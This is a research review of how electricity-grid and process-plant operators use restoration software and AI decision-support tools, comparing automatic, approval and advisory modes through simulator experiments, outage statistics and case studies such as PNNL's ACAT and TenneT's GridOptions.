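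Burnham and colleagues also built a game-theoretic model to study when an operator should follow FLISR. They adapted a model in which an attacker tries to seize a resource and a defender tries to keep it. In their version, the attacker is a storm or an equipment failure, which has no aims and is described only by how many faults it causes and when. The defender is the operator, who tries to restore power with the fewest customer-minutes of outage.

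The simulator represents the grid as a graph. Each node represents the customers on a section of line between switches and is weighted by their number. The edges are switches, each open or closed, automated or manual, and able to carry power in one direction or both. A fault changes the state of some switches. The operator then either accepts the FLISR plan or chooses which switches to operate, in what order and when.

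The researchers assumed that it takes one minute to approve a FLISR plan, one minute to operate an automated switch and five minutes to operate a manual one. They also assumed that a skilled operator needs two minutes to devise a plan of her own and a less skilled operator needs five. They said these figures were illustrative and did not come from real data.

In their first example, the automated switches fail and someone has to operate them by hand. Following the FLISR plan then takes longer than it should, and a skilled operator does better by restoring customers in a different order. In a small case that uses their times but invented customer numbers, the plan restores 100 customers and then 500, with one switch for each group. By hand, the groups get power after 6 and 11 minutes, a total of 6,100 customer-minutes without power. A skilled operator who reverses the order restores the 500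 after 7 minutes and the 100 after 12, which reduces the total to 4,700. A less skilled operator who spends five minutes working out the better order reaches 6,500, which is worse than following the plan.

### When waiting pays

In the second example, a storm causes two faults. One operator immediately accepts the FLISR plan for the first fault, and the software reroutes power over a line that the second fault then hits. She accepts another plan for that fault. The other operator expects more damage and waits 40 minutes for the storm to pass. He then plans for both faults together, sends out two crews and has fewer customer-minutes of interruption.

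Waiting is better in this example partly because the operator who waits has two crews working in parallel. The operator who does not wait seems to have one crew, which repairs the first fault in 73 minutes and then the second in 60. She could have accepted the plan and still called a second crew. The example also relies on research from 2012 and 2013 which suggested that FLISR deals with faults one at a time. Starting early would be less of a disadvantage if the software could plan for several faults together.

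The second fault is also certain in the example, whereas an operator in a real storm would have to judge how likely it was. Suppose rerouting now would give N customers power W minutes sooner. Let r be the chance that another fault hits the borrowed line, and D the extra customer-minutes that rerouting would then cost compared with waiting. Waiting is better when

r·D > (1 − r)·N·W

With 1,000 customers, a 40-minute wait and a D of 100,000, waiting is better if r is above about 29%. If the storm will pass in 10 minutes, the threshold falls to about 9%. On a calm day, when a second fault is very unlikely, the operator should accept a sound plan straight away. Isolating the fault and rerouting only customers for whom a sheltered line is available may be better than either waiting or accepting the plan.

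Simulations that treat an operator's delay only as lost time leave out any benefit of thinking longer. *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution* assumed that operators always find the best layout, so thinking longer could never improve the result. An average delay of 40 minutes added about 13% to the hours each customer spent without power. Failures in the communication network roughly doubled those hours even before operator delay was included.

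### Later work

In 2015, Burnham and colleagues named other Vermont companies, including Burlington Electric, as partners and planned further field studies and simulator exercises. The 2016 experiment included only Green Mountain Power, and Sandia does not appear to have published a later experiment with the other companies. The researchers wrote that they needed a company with more operators.

A rough calculation suggests that an experiment would need about 34 operators, each restoring power with and without a FLISR plan in comparable outages. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, an average benefit half as large as the typical variation in benefit between operators. Green Mountain Power had 14 operators in all when the researchers interviewed them, so several companies would have to take part. They would also need to use the same software, or differences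 between programs would obscure differences between people.

Sandia has since worked on black start, the restoration of a grid after a complete shutdown. SoS-VO's *A Fresh Look at Restoring Power to the Grid* describes a computer model that combines an optimiser with simulated operators who do not know the state of every generator and line. This is more realistic than assuming that operators always find the best remedy, but no person makes decisions in the model.

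*Explainable Post-Disaster Grid Observability Recovery Using Human-Oversight Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a tool for restoring phasor measurement units after a disaster. These sensors let operators see the state of the grid. A language model selects which calculation to request, and conventional software computes the restoration plan and checks the result. The operator reviews each proposed step and can approve or change it, and the tool logs inputs, outputs and explanations. The evaluation was not a statistical study of users, so it does not establish how often operators would catch a bad step.

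## Experiments with people using AI recommendations and new displays

After Sandia's tests of conventional automation, the US laboratory PNNL tested an AI tool in a full control-room simulator, but with only one participant. Larger experiments on AI advice used a simulated chemical plant, and most of their participants were students.

### ACAT and its one participant

PNNL's AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) recommends remedial actions for the overloads and voltage problems that contingency analysis predicts. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm that compares the present grid with known stable states and works out steps towards one of them. A neural network then checks whether those steps would cause new violations. ACAT works in advisory mode and displays the steps as text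 on a large monitor. It was an early prototype, trained on one grid model with a fixed layout.

The participant in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several electricity companies and had experience of real-time control-room operation. Because of COVID restrictions, he worked alone, playing three roles that different people would normally fill in a control room. He had not used the simulated grid before and spent the first day learning it.

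He sat at two consoles, one representing the real grid and the other a copy on which he could test a remedy first. He also had a paper operations manual. Over two days he solved seven scenarios with and without ACAT, never the same scenario twice on one day. Each trial lasted roughly 10 minutes, and afterwards he rated his trust and workload in questionnaires. A chest harness recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats vary less when someone is concentrating hard. The researchers did not track his gaze.

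They also calculated an action penalty, which rises with the amount of switching and the size of the changes in plant output. A low score means that he solved the problem with little disturbance to the grid. The table shows his first attempt without ACAT and his attempt with it.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
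| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 | 0 (solved from memory) | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloads after a line loss | Easy | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Overloads after a transformer loss | Medium | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after a line loss | Medium | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse after a transformer loss | Medium | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
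| Possible blackout | Hard | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, but the order of the trials explains much of the pattern. In three of the four slower cases, he had ACAT on his first attempt, when the problem was new to him. He attributed his shorter times in later trials to knowing the grid better. The effect of ACAT on his times was not statistically significant.

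The slowdown was clearest for the loss of a transformer in the south, because he had already solved that scenario without ACAT. With the tool he needed seven and a half minutes longer, partly because he kept checking its advice. That is half of the 15 minutes the operations manual allowed for correcting the most serious violations. His solution with ACAT disturbed the grid only half as much as his first one, which Wenskovitch and colleagues took as a sign that ACAT's advice was technically sound. But some of the improvement probably came from practice, because when he ran the scenario again without ACAT, he needed only 150 seconds and cut the penalty from 369 to 285.

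A later PNNL paper, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), made a different comparison, counting only continuous changes such as raising a plant's output. The person with the tool did as well as or better than the person alone in 57% of scenarios, and better than the tool alone in 83%. Four scenarios out of seven would give 57%, which is hardly more than chance. In these results, the person improved the tool's plans more reliably than the tool improved the person's.

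### Why he ignored most of the advice

The participant told the researchers that interpreting a recommendation took longer than solving the problem himself. ACAT identified places on the grid by their numbers in its model, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each step. ACAT also recommended shedding load too often, and it never suggested switching a line or starting an idle plant. He solved all the scenarios without shedding load.

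The participant's trust in ACAT fell quickly. After the first scenario, he rated its reliability and competence about as highly as those of the operations manual. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated ACAT lower than the manual on every aspect of trust, with averages of about 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5, against 3.0 to 3.3 for the manual. His heartbeat suggested that he worked harder with ACAT in three of the six scenarios with enough data, and less hard in one. He rated his workload as low with or without the tool.

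Wenskovitch and colleagues describe this as disuse of the tool. It is doubtful that it was under-reliance, because a tool that cuts off customers unnecessarily deserves little trust. They concluded that ACAT had to give better recommendations as well as be easier to understand. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) had already listed accuracy and a clear message among the conditions for control-room staff to accept a new tool, and ACAT met neither condition.

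One of his mistakes bears on authority. In the voltage-collapse scenario, he found a remedy with ACAT available and tested it on the copy of the grid, where it cleared every violation. On the console that represented the real grid, he left out one step, switching a reactor (a device that helps control voltage). He was confident that the other steps would be enough, but violations remained. In approval mode, the software would have carried out the whole plan he had tested. Operators may therefore benefit from letting the software execute a plan even when they do not need its advice.

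In the hard scenario, the contingency-analysis software could not produce a result, so he had only the manual and, in one trial, ACAT. Independent advice should be most valuable here. He cleared all the violations with ACAT and left a very small one without it. But with ACAT he took three minutes longer and changed the grid more, and he still trusted the manual far more than ACAT.

One participant is enough to reveal that a tool uses the wrong names for substations, since a second person would probably have noticed the same fault. But this participant's results cannot show whether ACAT would make operators in general faster or slower, because they also depend on his habits, his unfamiliarity with the grid and the order of the trials. He was also not a working shift operator. The researchers planned a larger study with several engineers.

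### A chemical plant as a substitute

The closest controlled evidence comes from a simulated chemical control room. Researchers in Turin and Dublin simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Its operators have no N−1 rule to follow or neighbouring companies to coordinate with, but like grid operators they watch screens, sort through alarms, follow procedures and take over by hand when an automatic controller fails, often with only minutes to act. The researchers could also compare groups of people with and without AI advice, which PNNL could not do.

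Ninety-two people took part, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe four groups:

| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | Paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by urgency | Paper | No |
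| 3 | Ranked by urgency | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by urgency | On screen | Yes |

Each person had an hour of training and then worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, a pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed. The backup took time to start, so the participant also had to slow the pump that was emptying the tank. The third began with a failed temperature controller that nobody could fix from the control room. The participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field worker made the repair.

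### Ranked alarms and paper procedures

Groups 1 and 2 differed only in the alarm display. People without a ranking tried one alarm after another, reacted more slowly, opened more screens than they needed and acknowledged more alarms. This result concerns conventional display design, and it supports the grid operators' complaints about unranked alarms.

A ranking did not solve every problem. In the third scenario the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but they all kept attending to the other alarms that were going off. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue.

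Moving procedures from paper to a screen brought no clear benefit. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared two groups, with 46 people in total. The group with paper procedures had slightly better situation awareness than the group with digital ones, and preferred paper. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures likewise rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did. The differences are small, and student participants may be more used to paper than operators are.

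### What the AI advice changed

The AI system combined two programs, according to Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. The first is a dynamic influence diagram, a model that connects measurements, possible faults, decisions and costs through probabilities. For each action it calculates

expected utility = sum of (value of each outcome × probability of that outcome)

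and recommends the action with the highest total. The second program learned by trial and error in the simulator, and it supplies an exact setting where the diagram gives only a range. In the first scenario the diagram advised a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour, and the second program proposed 5.6. If it had proposed 8, the panel would have shown only the range. The participant had to acknowledge the advice and then carry it out by hand, so this was advisory mode.

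The group with AI advice acted sooner. The times below are averages for 21 people in each group. The first reaction is when they switched from automatic to manual control, and the response is when they made the correction.

| Scenario | First reaction without AI (seconds) | First reaction with AI | Response without AI | Response with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: pressure controller | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
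| 2: nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| 3: temperature controller | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The difference in first reaction times was statistically significant in the first two scenarios, but the difference in response times was significant only in the second. In the third and hardest scenario, the researchers found no significant gain in reaction, response or overall performance. Times also varied widely among people with AI, and in the first two scenarios the standard deviation of their reaction times was larger than the average. In an earlier experiment cited by Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with a decision-support tool for nuclear plants.

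The experiment cannot separate the effect of the AI panel's recommendations from the effect of its earlier warning. The panel could name the cause of a problem before any alarm sounded. Amazu and colleagues asked most participants their first question about the situation around the sixth minute, but asked the AI group as early as the second because the panel's suggestions came sooner. That head start of up to four minutes is longer than the gain in reaction time, which was between one and three and a half minutes, so an early warning with no recommendation might have produced the same gain.

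### Workload and gaze

The groups' answers to a standard workload questionnaire were similar overall, although the people with AI advice reported less frustration. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41 participants and found that pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, were 5 to 9% smaller with AI advice (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. The analysis appears to treat each person's three scenarios as if they came from different people, which would make the pupil result look more certain than it is.

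Smaller pupils may not be a good sign, because someone who copies a number from a panel works less hard than someone who diagnoses the fault, and may understand the fault less well. Abbas and colleagues noted that the people with AI advice seemed to find the task less demanding or less engaging.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where participants looked. During critical alarms, people with AI advice looked more at the suggestion and the control they had to adjust than at the procedure. But some read only the AI panel, some only the procedures, and others checked one against the other. Engineers have also piloted eye tracking with a simulated electricity grid as a measure of situation awareness, because a fast response does not prove that someone has understood a display.

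### Results that conflict

In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, participants with AI advice scored lower than those without it on questions about the plant that they answered while working. This contradicts their abstract, where they write that the AI system increased situation awareness. Participants' ratings of their own awareness, collected in a separate questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups. The questions asked during the work are probably the better evidence, because people who had lost track of the plant might not know it.

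Even so, the two groups' awareness results are not a fair comparison. Participants without AI were asked which alarm to check first and why an alarm had sounded. Amazu and colleagues list different questions for the AI group, such as what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. The AI group also answered its first question earlier, when there was less to know. The drop in awareness is plausible and fits the lumberjack effect, but this experiment gives only weak support for it.

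The reported results for overall performance are also contradictory. In the results section of the preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the group without AI performed better overall, but in the preprint's discussion and the journal version, the group with AI did. The faster recovery with AI supports the journal version. Both versions give a total of 47 participants but list groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.

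Within the AI group, people who followed the suggestions more closely recovered faster and showed better awareness. This doesn't prove that following the advice helped them, because the suggestions were close to the best possible settings, and anyone who understood the plant well would have chosen similar settings anyway.

### How people missed or dropped good advice

The errors Amazu and colleagues observed are more informative than the averages. Several participants did not immediately notice a suggestion, and some failed to solve the problem because they skipped a crucial step in the advice. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. When participants tried to follow both the procedures and the AI, the two sometimes seemed to conflict, and some people then stopped using the AI.

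Other participants turned to it only when they realised that they had no time to go through the full procedure. To support this kind of use, Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding suggestions until the operator asks for them and encouraging her to rely on her own judgment first. They did not test the proposal, and it would lose some of the early reaction that was the system's main measured benefit. On a grid, it might suit day-ahead planning, where an operator has hours to think, but it would be a poor choice when an overloaded line will trip in six minutes.

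Abbas and colleagues suggest a different use of the machine: monitoring the person. They trained a statistical model on plant readings, alarms and participants' actions to predict who would fail in the third scenario, and report 95.8% accuracy. A system could use such a prediction to offer to take over, which would amount to approval mode. The researchers do not describe testing the model on new participants, and no participant worked with a system that offered to take over.

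### What nobody varied

In the chemical plant experiment, the advice was good but most participants were students, and in the ACAT trials, the person was an expert but the advice was often poor. Neither experiment therefore shows how often a trained operator would catch a rare mistake by a machine that is usually right, which is the quantity q in the earlier calculation about approval mode.

Both experiments used only the advisory mode of authority, and Sandia's restoration experiment used only approval mode. None of the three varied lead time while holding the content of the advice constant.

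The European research project AI4REALNET planned a broader evaluation of AI assistants, with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. For the questions here, pairs of scenarios that differ in only one respect would be more useful than more indicators. An experiment could show operators the same recommendation 10 or 35 minutes before a line trips, and have the software either wait for their approval or act unless they object. Experiments could start with the timeframes for which Koster and colleagues designed their patterns.

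Such an experiment does not have to be very large. Suppose 34 operators, the number estimated earlier for a restoration experiment, each received one wrong plan in approval mode and 70% caught it. The true catch rate would probably be between about 55% and 85%. In the earlier restoration example, that range puts the break-even error rate between about 6% and 10%, which is precise enough for a grid company whose software has an error rate well outside that range, such as 2% or 20%.

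Making the errors rare enough to test Bainbridge's warning about reliable machines is harder. If one plan in 20 is wrong and each plan takes 10 minutes, an operator would spend more than three hours in the simulator for each error.

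## Outage records from automatic and operator-approved restoration

Grid companies have used restoration software on real faults for years, some in automatic mode and others requiring operator approval. Their outage records cover far more events than any simulator experiment, but nobody assigned the modes at random, and the companies had to estimate what would have happened without the software. The software is all conventional automation, not AI.

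### FLISR on one feeder

A feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to customers. Suppose one serves 1,500 customers, and two switches, A and B, divide it into three sections of 500 customers each. A normally open tie switch at the far end can connect it to a neighbouring feeder.

A tree falls on the middle section. The substation breaker trips, and all 1,500 customers lose power. The breaker closes again briefly in case the branch has dropped clear, finds the fault still there and locks open. FLISR then takes over:

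1. Sensors at switch A recorded a surge of current and those at switch B did not, so the fault must lie between the two.
2. The software checks whether the neighbouring feeder can supply another 500 customers without an overload.
3. It opens switches A and B, which isolates the middle section.
4. It closes the substation breaker to restore the first section, and the tie switch to restore the last section from the neighbouring feeder.

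If the tie switch closed while B was still closed, the neighbouring feeder would send current into the fault and could trip as well. After step 4, 1,000 customers have power. The other 500 wait for a crew, which has only one section to search.

By default, Oracle's software waits 10 seconds for measurements and allows 15 for the calculation, so automatic switching starts within about 25 seconds of the breaker locking open.

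### The 2014 comparison

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) is the main comparison of automatic and operator-approved restoration. It covers 266 FLISR operations at five US companies between April 2013 and March 2014. Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while switching that an operator had to validate could take five minutes or more.

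| | Operator validates | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted, estimate without FLISR | 230,388 | 231,799 |
| Customers interrupted, actual | 148,917 | 104,781 |
| Reduction | 35% | 55% |
| Customer-minutes, estimate without FLISR | 15.0 million | 20.7 million |
| Customer-minutes, actual | 7.9 million | 9.8 million |
| Reduction | 47% | 53% |

Automatic switching looks 20 percentage points better by the number of customers interrupted, but only 6 points better by customer-minutes.

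### The five-minute threshold

The first gap is so much larger because US companies count an outage as an interruption only if it lasts more than about five minutes. Suppose that on the feeder with the fallen tree, a crew would take an hour to restore the 1,000 customers on the healthy sections without FLISR, and that the 500 on the damaged section wait two hours in every case.

| 1,000 customers restored after | Interruptions counted | Reduction | Customer-minutes | Reduction |
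|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes (no FLISR) | 1,500 | – | 120,000 | – |
| 1 minute (automatic) | 500 | 67% | 61,000 | 49% |
| 4 minutes (quick approval) | 500 | 67% | 64,000 | 47% |
| 6 minutes (slower approval) | 1,500 | 0% | 66,000 | 45% |

An operator who restores power in four minutes gets the same credit for avoiding interruptions as automatic switching does. If she takes six minutes, she gets none, although her customers wait only five minutes longer than they would have under automatic switching.

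Interruptions still fell by 35% at the five companies where operators approved the switching. Either many approvals must have come in under five minutes, or the new switches must have kept some customers from losing power at all. *Chattanooga Electric Power Board Case Study* (Glass, Melin and colleagues, 2015) describes how switches can prevent an outage for some customers. An automated switch close to the fault opens by itself, and customers between it and the substation keep their power. When some circuits in Chattanooga failed to restore themselves, a dispatcher generally needed only two to three minutes to notice the problem, review the options and switch by remote control.

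The customer-minutes give a rough idea of how much outage time approval adds. If the validated operations had matched the automatic ones, each affected customer would have been without power for just under four minutes less on average. For a fault that cuts off 1,500 customers, that is about 5,500 customer-minutes, close to the 5,000 assumed in the earlier calculation of when approval is worth the delay. The records contain no data on the benefit of approval, because the U.S. Department of Energy did not count how many wrong plans operators rejected or how many the software carried out.

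### What else differed between the two groups

Only one of the five companies, CenterPoint Energy in Houston, required validation throughout. NSTAR in Massachusetts changed from validation to automatic switching during 2013, and the other three used fully automatic switching. Comparing validated with automatic switching therefore largely means comparing Houston with other places.

The companies also chose their feeders differently. Pepco Holdings, around Washington, D.C., chose its worst-performing feeders. Duke Energy considered past outages, communications and the kinds of customer on the line. CenterPoint concentrated on central Houston, the petrochemical plants along the ship channel and unreliable areas in the north. Dividing the estimated customer-minutes by the number of customers shows that outages without FLISR would have averaged 65 minutes in the validated group and 89 in the automatic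 group, so the two groups faced different kinds of fault.

The type of outage could explain most of the larger gap. FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by 37% when a whole feeder lost power and by 55% when only part of it did, almost the same difference as between the modes. The U.S. Department of Energy did not break the results down by mode and type together, but its totals are consistent with every validated operation having followed a whole-feeder outage. If so, the type of outage alone would produce reductions of 37% for validated operations and 53% for automatic ones. The real split was probably less extreme, but the published figures don't include it.

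This does not explain the gap in customer-minutes, because FLISR cut customer-minutes by about half for both types. A delay of a few minutes is a plausible cause, but other differences between the companies could also produce the gap.

According to the summary, FLISR reduced the number of interrupted customers by 270,000 and customer-minutes of interruption by 38 million, but the reductions in the tables add up to about 208,000 and 18 million. The 38 million is even more than the 35.8 million customer-minutes estimated in the tables for all the outages without FLISR. The percentages in the summary match the tables, so they are safer to use.

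### Estimating outages that did not happen

Every figure for avoided outage minutes depends on an estimate of how long customers would otherwise have waited. Alabama Power, which runs FLISR in automatic mode, uses the median length of all outages on its main distribution lines in the same operating area within four hours of the software's action. This adjusts for storms, time of day and distance. T&D World's *The Life and Impact of FISR and Fault Location at Alabama Power*, an article by one of the company's engineers, says that the industry has little consensus on a method.

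By Alabama Power's method, the software saved 260 million customer-minutes between 2018 and July 2022 by restoring power to 724,000 customers. That is about six hours per customer, several times the outage lengths in the 2014 comparison. Hurricanes probably account for much of the difference, since each customer the software reconnects during a hurricane counts as a very long outage avoided. Counting the full outage would overstate the savings if the line failed again an hour later.

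Chattanooga's figures depend just as heavily on the method. After a storm on 5 July 2012, automatic switching spared 40,579 of the 72,622 customers who would otherwise have had a lasting outage. Glass and colleagues estimated that without automation, ten crews would have needed 16.8 hours to restore power on 56 damaged feeders. If each spared customer had waited that long, automation would have saved about 41 million customer-minutes, eight times the 4.9 million they reported. They may have meant 16.8 hours as the time to restore the last feeder, but they do not explain the difference.

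Average outage length can also be misleading. In normal conditions, the average Chattanooga customer's time without power fell from 112 minutes a year to 62, and the number of interruptions fell from 1.42 to 0.69. But the average interruption grew from 79 minutes to 89, because automation had removed many of the shorter interruptions from the count and most of those that remained needed a repair.

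### Why companies start with approval and later drop it

NSTAR's operators originally worked out the switching and carried it out themselves. Later, software proposed a switching sequence from simulations and an operator had to validate it. After testing all 166 of its restoration schemes this way, the company made them fully automatic. CenterPoint planned to do the same, but first wanted more experience to be sure that its field devices and central software were accurate and reliable. It intended to try full automation on a few substations before extending it.

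In both cases approval was partly a test of the software. An operator who compares each plan with the one she would have made can find a wrong switch position or a missing line before the software acts on it. G&W Electric (2019), which sells such software, says one customer chose a semi-automatic mode for a similar reason, so that operators would receive the proposed steps and see how and why the system would respond.

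Alabama Power checked its data instead of relying on operators to find errors one outage at a time. It enabled its restoration software at about 60 substations at a time, and over roughly 18 months it corrected records for more than 9,000 wires and 1,600 fuses and fixed 138 bad sensors. According to T&D World's *Alabama Power's Distribution System Advancements*, the software can also run in an advisory mode that draws on all the switches on the network. Automatic mode uses only the switches the software can operate, so an advisory plan may restore more customers, though more slowly.

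Power companies also have a financial reason to stop requiring operator approval. In many US states, a company's earnings depend partly on its reliability figures. If those figures include the number of interruptions, cutting restoration from six minutes to four is worth far more to the company than cutting it from 60 to 58, although customers gain the same two minutes. Judging by the Chattanooga dispatchers' times, a company could get much of this financial benefit with a faster approval screen, but automatic mode is more certain to deliver it.

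Companies seldom have to choose one mode for the whole network. Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode* describes settings for the whole network and for each feeder, and the software follows the more cautious of the two. Even in automatic mode, it passes a plan to the operator if the calculation takes too long or, according to Oracle's documentation, if it detects an overload. This leaves the operator with the hardest cases, as Bainbridge warned, and makes the operator's results look worse in any statistic that compares plans by who carried them out.

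### Failures and deliberate shutdowns

Most recorded failures are failures to act. Between January and July 2022, Alabama Power's software could not carry out 17% of the plans it found. Sometimes a device in the field did not operate, sometimes the network model was wrong, and sometimes the software found an overload or a voltage problem and left the decision to an operator. NSTAR found that its radio network did not reach some of its new switches, and dead batteries were among the most common maintenance problems at the five companies. None of these accounts includes a count of harmful actions, such as sending power into a damaged line. Such cases may be rare, or companies may not publish them.

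Opinions differ on whether to leave the software on during storms. During Hurricane Zeta in October 2020, Alabama Power's software carried out 84 plans and restored 45,991 customers, about a tenth of the 433,000 without power at the peak. About 64% of the restored sections kept their power for the rest of the storm, and the others lost it again. The company's staff have debated whether it would be simpler to leave the network as it was, so that operators and crews know its layout. In the earlier storm calculation, a one-in-three chance of a second fault was enough to justify waiting 40 minutes. After a hurricane the wait may be a day or more, so restoring customers at once is probably worth the risk, unless the changed layout slows repairs.

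Crew safety depends on what operators enter into the system. Oracle's software can be set to exclude any plan that would operate a switch with a safety tag or one where a crew is working, and Alabama Power's software also avoids tagged switches.

If operators deliberately cut off a neighbourhood to save the wider grid, FLISR could also treat this as a fault and reconnect the customers. This is presumably why Oracle includes a setting that shuts FLISR down across the whole network when a load-shedding signal arrives. Since June 2021, Alabama Power's software has responded when a substation loses its transmission supply, after checking that voltage and current are both very low and that no sensor reports a fault. Previously, distribution operators had to phone the transmission control room to confirm the loss. The change saves time, but it also removes a call in which someone could have said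 the disconnection was deliberate.

A PG&E procedure requires the company's distribution operators in California to disable FLISR on circuits that feed designated high-fire-risk areas. PG&E also uses sensitive settings that cut power within a tenth of a second of detecting a threat, according to its *Wildfire Mitigation Plan & Related Documents*. PG&E's *Enhanced Power Line Safety Settings (EPSS) and Patrol Process* (2022) requires operators who turn on these settings for a circuit with FLISR to record that FLISR is disabled. PG&E probably restricts FLISR because closing a switch onto a broken line in dry grass can start a fire, and the customer-minutes that FLISR saves are small compared with that harm.

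The average time a PG&E customer spent without power rose 188% between 2015 and 2024, according to Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2025). The monitor linked the increase to a shift in spending from reliability to wildfire prevention and to the introduction of the sensitive settings and planned shutoffs. It did not estimate how much of the increase came from disabling FLISR. Fires started by PG&E's equipment in high-threat areas fell from 257 in 2018 to 113 in 2023. The company is now correcting circuits left in abnormal layouts so that it can use FLISR more widely.

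### Growth since 2014

Use of fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) has spread, but newer figures do not compare automatic with operator-approved restoration. *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (T&D World, 2026) reports that PG&E had installed FLISR on about 30% of its circuits, at a cost of $194 million, and estimated that it had avoided 391 million customer-minutes of interruption. National Grid extended it from 6.4% to about 9% of its New York customers in the year to March 2025 and aims for 60%. A fair comparison would need a company that used both modes on the same feeders. NSTAR did so in 2013, but the U.S. Department of Energy did not publish its results separately.

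Solar panels and batteries on the feeders are making the software's task harder. Brian Deaver of the Electric Power Research Institute told T&D World that FLISR was originally designed for feeders with a single source of power, and that the industry still has no standard performance tests for it. On the feeder with the fallen tree, a large battery beyond switch B could send current back towards the fault. The sensor at B would record a surge too, and software that ignored the direction of the current would place the fault in the wrong section. An operator asked to approve the plan would see the same sensor reading, and might need a call from the crew to know it was misleading.

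## AI tools and operator overrides in working control rooms

Restoration software acts on one or two feeders after a fault. The tools in transmission control rooms and national balancing centres choose among far more actions and make most of their proposals before anything has failed. Operators can usually reject these proposals. TenneT has studied how its operators use one such tool, GridOptions, which it describes as AI. In California and Britain, the main dispatch software is conventional optimisation, and official figures give some idea of how often operators depart from it or from the cheapest plan.

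### What GridOptions recommends

GridOptions proposes cost-free switching actions that change how lines connect inside substations. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool showed that even simple strategies of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20%. The tool's developers report in *GridOptions Tool* that its strategies significantly improve on those operators already knew. Neither result measures what happened on the grid once operators had these strategies.

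The tool works mainly by search. It calculates the power flows for many configurations and scores each on how well it keeps the grid within its limits and how complicated it is to carry out. It then keeps a set of good strategies that differ from one another. The tool is therefore closer to traditional optimisation methods than to a neural network trained on past data, and an operator can check its power flows in an ordinary simulator.

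In an invented example, GridOptions forecasts an overload from 16:00 to 19:00 and offers three strategies. The first opens a single breaker and leaves a line at 103% of its limit for an hour. The second clears the overload but needs six switching steps at two substations. The third uses a different substation and leaves a small overload at 18:00. The operator knows that a crew will be working at one of the second strategy's substations all afternoon, so she picks the third and plans a small redispatch for 18:00. If the tool had offered only the second strategy, she would have had to reject it and start again by hand.

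GridOptions works in advisory mode. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion*, call its approach "evaluative AI", meaning that the tool gives evidence for and against several options. They argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, which is plausible, but their study did not compare the tool with a version that makes a single recommendation.

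### The 2025 evaluation

All eight of the tool's users, senior operators at TenneT, took part in the evaluation, each in an individual session in the control room. They answered a questionnaire about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks, and the researchers noted whether they finished each one alone, with help or not at all. Nobody failed a task. Four operators made no mistakes, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often.

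Three of the eight returned for a second session. The researchers chose two for doing very well in the first session and one for doing less well. They recorded the three solving a few broader tasks in their own way. Afterwards, the participants rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69.2 |
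| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (0 is the lowest possible) | 3 | 0 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 3 | 100 |
| Consistency between operators | 3 | 99.3 |

The recordings show a pattern of 20 steps. The operator opens the tool, chooses the day and the version of the forecast, and looks at what will happen if nobody acts. She finds the congested hours and then the overloaded lines. Next she adds the tool's strategies to the table, picks the best one and checks its effect on each line. Finally she opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to operate.

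The only deviation was that operators sometimes left out the drawing because they already knew the switching. This saves time when the strategy is familiar, but it would be a bad habit if the tool ever proposed a slightly different version, because operators would see the difference in the drawing.

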